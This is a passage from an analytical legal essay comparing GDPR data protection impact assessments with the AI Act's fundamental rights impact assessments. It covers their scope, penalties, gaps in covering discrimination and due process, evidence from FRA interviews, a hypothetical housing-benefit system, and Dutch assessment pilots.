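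A template would help most with uneven quality. A field for each type of data makes it harder to leave out biometric vectors, and regulators can compare assessments more quickly if they all have the same layout. A template would help much less with assessments written to fit a decision. FC Barcelona's document already had a section for proportionality, and the club filled it with circular reasoning. More fields could make matters worse if teams spend their time completing ones that Article 35 does not require. The template does not address publication, so it would not increase outside scrutiny.

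The Commission has proposed changing Article 35 itself. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace the national lists of processing that needs a DPIA with EU-wide lists, and would provide for a common template and method. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported common templates but opposed the proposal's narrower definition of personal data, according to *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The separate AI regulation adopted in July 2026 left Article 35 unchanged. In November 2026, Rijo (2026) wrote in *DPIA* that the GDPR still prescribes no format.

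### Which of these faults Article 27 corrects

Article 27 does least to prevent assessments written to justify a decision already made. The assessment is due only before first use, which may come long after the purchase, and the article omits the necessity test. The circular reasoning in the Barcelona case would not clearly have breached any of the article's six requirements. The club would not have had to carry out a FRIA anyway, because it is a private association and Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are.

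The article does more to prevent vague descriptions of risk, because a deployer has to name the groups affected and the specific harms to each. An entry such as "privacy: low" is not enough. The deployer can still choose its own ratings, and no data protection officer has to review them.

The largest change is in outside scrutiny. Notification does not depend on the level of risk, so FC Barcelona's way of avoiding the regulator would not work. But before 2018, EU law already required organisations to notify regulators of most data processing. The GDPR abolished that duty because, according to recital 89, it took time and money without always improving protection. The new duty covers far fewer organisations and requires them to submit an analysis, so it may work better if the authorities have enough staff to read the submissions.

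An authority that reads a worrying FRIA can investigate and order the deployer to correct the problem, but deployers do not generally need approval before using a system. One important exception is live facial recognition by police in public places. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, police must complete a FRIA before using it, and a court or an independent authority must authorise each use, in advance except in urgent cases. An EU police force in the position of South Wales Police would therefore need outside authorisation as well as its own assessment.

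The public will see less than the regulator. Public authorities must still enter summaries in the EU database, because the July 2026 amendment shortened only the entries for systems whose providers say they are not high-risk. A summary shows that a system exists and that somebody assessed it, but it may not show that the assessment was bad, because the deployer writes the summary. For example, a faithful summary of FC Barcelona's document would have reported 17 risks, all low or negligible.

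Different regulators also oversee the two assessments, so in the earlier example, the bank's financial supervisor and its data protection authority might each miss what the other knew. Oversight is less divided for police, migration and border systems, where member states must assign market surveillance to the data protection authority or to a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

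The amended Article 77 partly closes the gap. It concerns public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the 2024 text, these bodies could request documents made under the AI Act and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended text, they send the request to that authority, which must give them access without undue delay and obtain the document from the deployer if necessary. The amendment adds an intermediary but also requires the authorities to help one another, and recital 36 confirms that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask an organisation directly.

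The right of access in Article 77 covers information "created or maintained" under the AI Act. A FRIA clearly qualifies, but a DPIA is required by the GDPR. If the bank copies its analysis of discrimination from the DPIA into the FRIA, an equality body can read it there. If the bank only inserts a cross-reference, it could argue that the analysis falls outside Article 77 and refuse to hand it over.

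### Penalties

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| No DPIA, or an inadequate one | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| No FRIA, or an inadequate one | Depends on national law |
| The same, where the AI Office supervises the deployer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The first row comes from Article 83(4) of the GDPR. In the AI Act, the limit of €15 million or 3% in Article 99(4) applies only to breaches of the provisions it lists, which include deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not Article 27. The July 2026 regulation added an entry on cooperation between companies in the supply chain, but again left Article 27 out.

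Skipping a FRIA can still lead to penalties. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may include fines, warnings and other measures, so the same omission could lead to a large fine in one country and a warning in another.

The third row of the table will seldom apply, because the AI Office supervises deployers only for certain systems, and only if they or their corporate group also provide the system. An example would be an AI developer that runs a school and selects its pupils with a system built on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine a breach of any provision, expressly including those missing from Article 99(4). Smaller companies face the lower of the two limits in that row instead of the higher.

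Public authorities may face a heavier penalty for failing to publish a summary of their FRIA than for failing to write the FRIA. Article 26 requires them to register their use of a high-risk system, and it is on the list of provisions whose breach can be fined up to €15 million. An authority that fails to register, and so never publishes its summary, could face that fine if its country allows fines against public bodies. The Act sets no amount for failing to write the FRIA.

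## Whether a data protection form can capture the harms of AI

One argument for relying on the DPIA alone is that Article 35(1) of the GDPR refers to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", a much wider category than privacy. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that the phrase primarily concerns data protection and privacy but may also involve other rights, including free speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. Article 35(7)(d) also requires the controller's safeguards to take account of the rights of "other persons concerned" as well as those of data subjects.

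On this view, a bank that leaves discrimination out of its DPIA has done the DPIA badly, and the remedy is to enforce the GDPR. A second assessment would add little, especially since most Annex III uses need a DPIA anyway. The DPIA also includes a test of necessity and proportionality, which Article 27 lacks.

### Where the DPIA stops

The duty to carry out an assessment under Article 35 depends on risks to natural persons in general, but the assessment itself is narrower. The controller has to assess the impact of the processing "on the protection of personal data", and Article 35(7)(c) covers only risks to data subjects. Under point (d), the controller must also consider other people when choosing safeguards, but it may not have worked out how the processing could affect them.

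If a system processes no personal data, no DPIA is due at all. Lawrence-Archer (2023), in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion from the data rights firm AWO, gives four examples of how such a gap could arise:

- a navigation system sends drivers through quiet streets, where residents then face more pollution and accidents;
- police use anonymised crime statistics to allocate patrols, and send more of them to districts with many ethnic minority residents;
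- a railway sets fares by predicted demand, which raises costs for people who live far from work;
- a border agency predicts where unseaworthy boats will appear, and sends no patrols to the other areas.

These examples show that a DPIA can miss serious harm, but Article 27 would probably miss it too. The opinion, from August 2023, assessed Parliament's draft. Annex III as adopted covers police systems that assess individuals, not ones that rank districts, and it doesn't list rail fares. The navigation company is a private firm with no FRIA duty. The border agency's system comes closest to being covered, because Annex III includes systems that detect people in the context of migration, but itforecasts where boats will appear rather than detecting people.

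Lawrence-Archer also argues that, in practice, DPIAs focus on privacy and data security. The French authority's guidance explains risk through events such as unauthorised access to data. A Dutch government page describes the DPIA as a way to prevent privacy breaches. The Irish authority's examples include improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but not discrimination by a biased algorithm. Three pieces of guidance are thin evidence, and Lawrence-Archer concedes that the point can't be proved conclusively, partly because organisations publish so few DPIAs.

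### What organisations assess in practice

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), provides more direct evidence from 38 interviews held between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, 10 with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and 12 with experts. The interviews covered AI for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

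None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal and business risks. Some also tested for bias. Awareness of discrimination had grown since the agency's 2020 study, but it did not always lead to action. For example, one deployer in recruitment measured bias by age and gender but introduced no new measures or policies as a result.

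The interviewees often overlooked the right most closely connected with their own field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social assistance, although one provider in public benefits did raise the loss of income.

The condition that a system must process personal data also caused trouble. One system estimates the likelihood that a complaint to the police is false. According to an expert, its deployer had made no assessment because it believed the system did not process personal data. Another expert thought the system did. The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data could make such disputes more common. ECNL warns that companies could then call data non-personal because they themselves cannot link it to an individual.

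The FRIA duty also depends on the disputed classification of systems as high-risk. A provider can exempt an Annex III system from this classification if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The deployer of an exempted system does not have to carry out a FRIA, though it may still need a DPIA. FRA found that people working with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

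The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the FRIA duty did not yet apply. The study also can't show that DPIAs caused the narrow focus. Organisations may have assessed data protection simply because the law required it, in which case a duty that covers other rights might lead them to assess those too. One provider in the asylum sector asked for a template like the DPIA because the DPIA forces people to think about the relevant questions.

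### Three harms from one benefits system

Suppose a city uses AI in its annual review of housing benefit. The system uses tenants' records to predict who no longer qualifies, and an official confirms each decision to stop payment. The city is both controller and deployer, and has to carry out both assessments.

If the city's system makes a mistake, a mother could lose the benefit and her family could fall behind on rent. In its DPIA, the city would record the data it holds on her, the chance of an error and the income she could lose. If the system uses household records, her children are data subjects too, and the city must assess the risks to them. But if it uses only her income and rent, Article 35(7)(c) of the GDPR does not cover the children. Article 27 of the AI Act does, because it requires the city to identify everyone the system's use is likely to affect and the specific harms to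 them, which here could include eviction or a change of school.

Neither assessment would capture the combined effect of several systems. If another agency's software stopped the family's childcare subsidy in the same month, each agency would assess only its own decision. Neither law clearly requires the city to consult the children's representatives when the system holds no data on the children. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. An expert interviewed by FRA said nobody involved seemed to have asked whether the system violated fundamental rights.

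**A group disadvantaged by a pattern.** Suppose the system wrongly stops payment to 3% of tenants in one district and 1% elsewhere. Many tenants in the district have several employers, so their payslips arrive late, and most belong to an ethnic minority. An official who opens a single file sees a late payslip, which looks like an ordinary reason to stop payment.

A city that reads Article 35 broadly would list discrimination in its DPIA. But data protection law also encourages the city to hold as little sensitive data as possible, so it might record as a safeguard that the system does not use ethnicity. Without data on ethnicity, the city would find it harder to detect ethnic discrimination. An interviewee in recruitment described this to FRA as a paradox, and another company used nationality in its bias tests as an admittedly poor substitute for ethnicity. The July 2026 amendment to the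 AI Act lets deployers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if, among other conditions, the processing is necessary and the data is later deleted. EDRi objects that this could make the use of such data routine.

Article 27 requires the city to name the affected groups and the risks to each, but it does not require a fairness test or set a fairness standard. The choice of test matters. The deployer of a system that assesses prisoners told FRA that two audits had found no bias in the variables it used, but an expert said the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. Both the data protection and the fundamental rights impact assessments can also miss a group that nobody thought to name, such as people across all districts who have several employers.

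A tenant is denied a fair hearing when she challenges the decision and the official can only tell her that her score was too low. In its DPIA, the city would describe how it informs people about the processing and how they can obtain human review of fully automated decisions. It might argue that the GDPR's special rules on fully automated decisions don't apply here because an official confirms the result, even if the official never disagrees with the system.

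In its FRIA, the city would describe its arrangements for human oversight and complaints. It could truthfully report that it has trained staff and a complaints desk even if none of its employees could explain a result. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in such decisions, but neither assessment expressly requires the city to check in advance that its officials can provide one.

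People also need to know that AI was used before they can challenge its use. Two deployers of a system that searches for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin told FRA that they do not inform applicants of its use. One added that an appeal can therefore address only whether the authority overlooked relevant sources, not whether it should have used AI.

### Whether Article 27 covers rights or only harms

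The tenant may have been ineligible. If so, she lost no money she was owed, but nobody gave her a proper hearing. It is unclear whether the city would have to record the lack of a hearing under Article 27(1)(d), because the provision refers to "specific risks of harm" and not to rights.

A wider objection to the FRIA is that none of the six points it must cover mentions a right, even though Article 27(1) opens by requiring an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights. Parliament's draft had separate points for compliance with fundamental rights law, the foreseeable impact on those rights, and harm to marginalised people. A deployer that follows the adopted list literally could complete the assessment without consulting the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

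The better legal reading is that the opening words govern the list, so a lost hearing counts as harm even without a financial loss. FRA also treats any potential interference with a right as a risk to it. But deployers will mostly follow the template, and the questions in the AI Office's draft follow the order of the six points. Asking under point (d) which Charter right each harm affects would largely solve the problem.

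### Assessments that start with the purpose

In 2021, the Dutch interior ministry commissioned a different kind of assessment, the IAMA, from Utrecht University. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) presents a second version, which marks the questions that correspond to Article 27. The assessment starts with the problem the organisation wants to solve, then covers data, use and human rights. The team finishes by advising whether to deploy the algorithm and on what conditions. The person with political or managerial responsibility can then approve the advice and decides whether to accept any remaining risks.

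The Dutch assessment also covers simple rule-based algorithms, some of which fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI but can still discriminate. It is harder to use for generative AI because, as Gerards and colleagues explain, an organisation usually cannot find out what data an outside supplier used for training, and a general-purpose system often lacks a clearly defined purpose.

FRA proposes four steps: describe the system, identify the people affected, assess and reduce the impact on their rights, and make a final judgement. It recommends that assessors always cover privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy, then add the rights specific to the field.

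| | Article 27 | Dutch assessment, version 2 | FRA's four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | The problem, main goal and sub-goals, before any technical question | Description of the system and its purpose |
| Affected groups | Categories of people and groups, with specific risks of harm | Impact on the people concerned and on society | People likely to be affected, with a prompt to consider vulnerable groups |
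| Participation | No duty to consult | Discussion among four to seven people, including a project leader, data scientist and lawyer | Consultation of experts and of affected people or their representatives |
| Option not to deploy | No express question | Advice on whether to deploy, plus an exit strategy | Whether the interference is necessary and acceptable, also compared with alternatives without AI |

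The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights similarly holds that an assessment must inform the decision to use a system rather than justify it afterwards. In the city's case, not deploying the system could mean keeping the old manual review, or continuing payments until an official has heard the tenant.

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from 15 pilots of the first version of the Dutch assessment with Dutch government organisations. Participants who had been sceptical came away with a good impression, and many valued hearing legal, technical and ethical views together. But the process was slow, and some organisations could not tell whether their technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. Too few municipalities applied, so the organisers opened the pilots to other public bodies.

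The written results were weaker than the discussions. In an evaluation for the interior ministry, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) reviewed ten completed rights assessments from five organisations. Four were of high quality, but the other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just keywords. Six privacy assessments from the same study, some of them DPIAs, were more consistent, ranging from reasonable to excellent. The rights assessments also tended to reflect the organisation's perspective rather than that of the citizens it might affect.

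Only volunteers took part, and the evaluators checked whether answers fitted the questions, not whether they were true. Still, the result counts against the idea that a broader form produces better assessments by itself. Organisations have had more practice with privacy assessments, which may explain part of the difference. The form's design may also explain part of it, since only seven of its 57 questions belonged to the human rights part. Blijden and colleagues recommend shortening the form and shifting its focus to that part.

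### One document or two

Before the AI Act was adopted, opponents of the FRIA argued that three other duties already served its purpose: the DPIA, the provider's risk management, and the reporting and monitoring of incidents. Lawrence-Archer rejected all three arguments. Risk management by the provider is not enough because a provider cannot foresee every use. For example, a system that predicts problem-solving skills does little harm when it sets the starting level in an online game, but much more when it sorts applicants for public jobs. Incident reports come too late to prevent the harm. The DPIA has the gaps described above, and organisations could avoid duplicating work by carrying out both assessments together.

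The opinion was right that existing duties did not amount to the FRIA in Parliament's draft, but its comparison is less favourable to the FRIA that became law. Two of the advantages it saw in the draft were mandatory consultation and the duty not to deploy without a plan to mitigate the risks, and the final text has neither. It also called the GDPR's consultation duty practically unenforceable, but even a qualified duty goes further than Article 27.

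Like industry associations such as Bitkom and BDI, participants in the Dutch pilots wanted less paperwork, and they asked for closer integration with the DPIA. Blijden and colleagues recommend studying whether one integrated assessment is possible. A single document need not weaken protection if it keeps every question from both laws. Bitkom's enhanced DPIA would weaken protection if it were still required only where personal data is processed, or if it still covered only data subjects.

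EDRi fears that deployers will use cross-references to claim that the DPIA covers everything, and carry out only part of the FRIA or none of it. It points out that some harms come from automation itself, the system's design or non-personal data. It also wants a FRIA to consider working conditions, imbalances of power and people's ability to challenge a result. ECNL adds that, in practice, DPIAs do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

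The amended Article 27(4) does not permit this shortcut, but whether deployers take it anyway will depend on what the market surveillance authority accepts. The authority could check that each passage cross-referenced under point (d) covers the same group and the same harm. If the city's entry on children refers to a paragraph about encryption, the city has not assessed the risk to the children.
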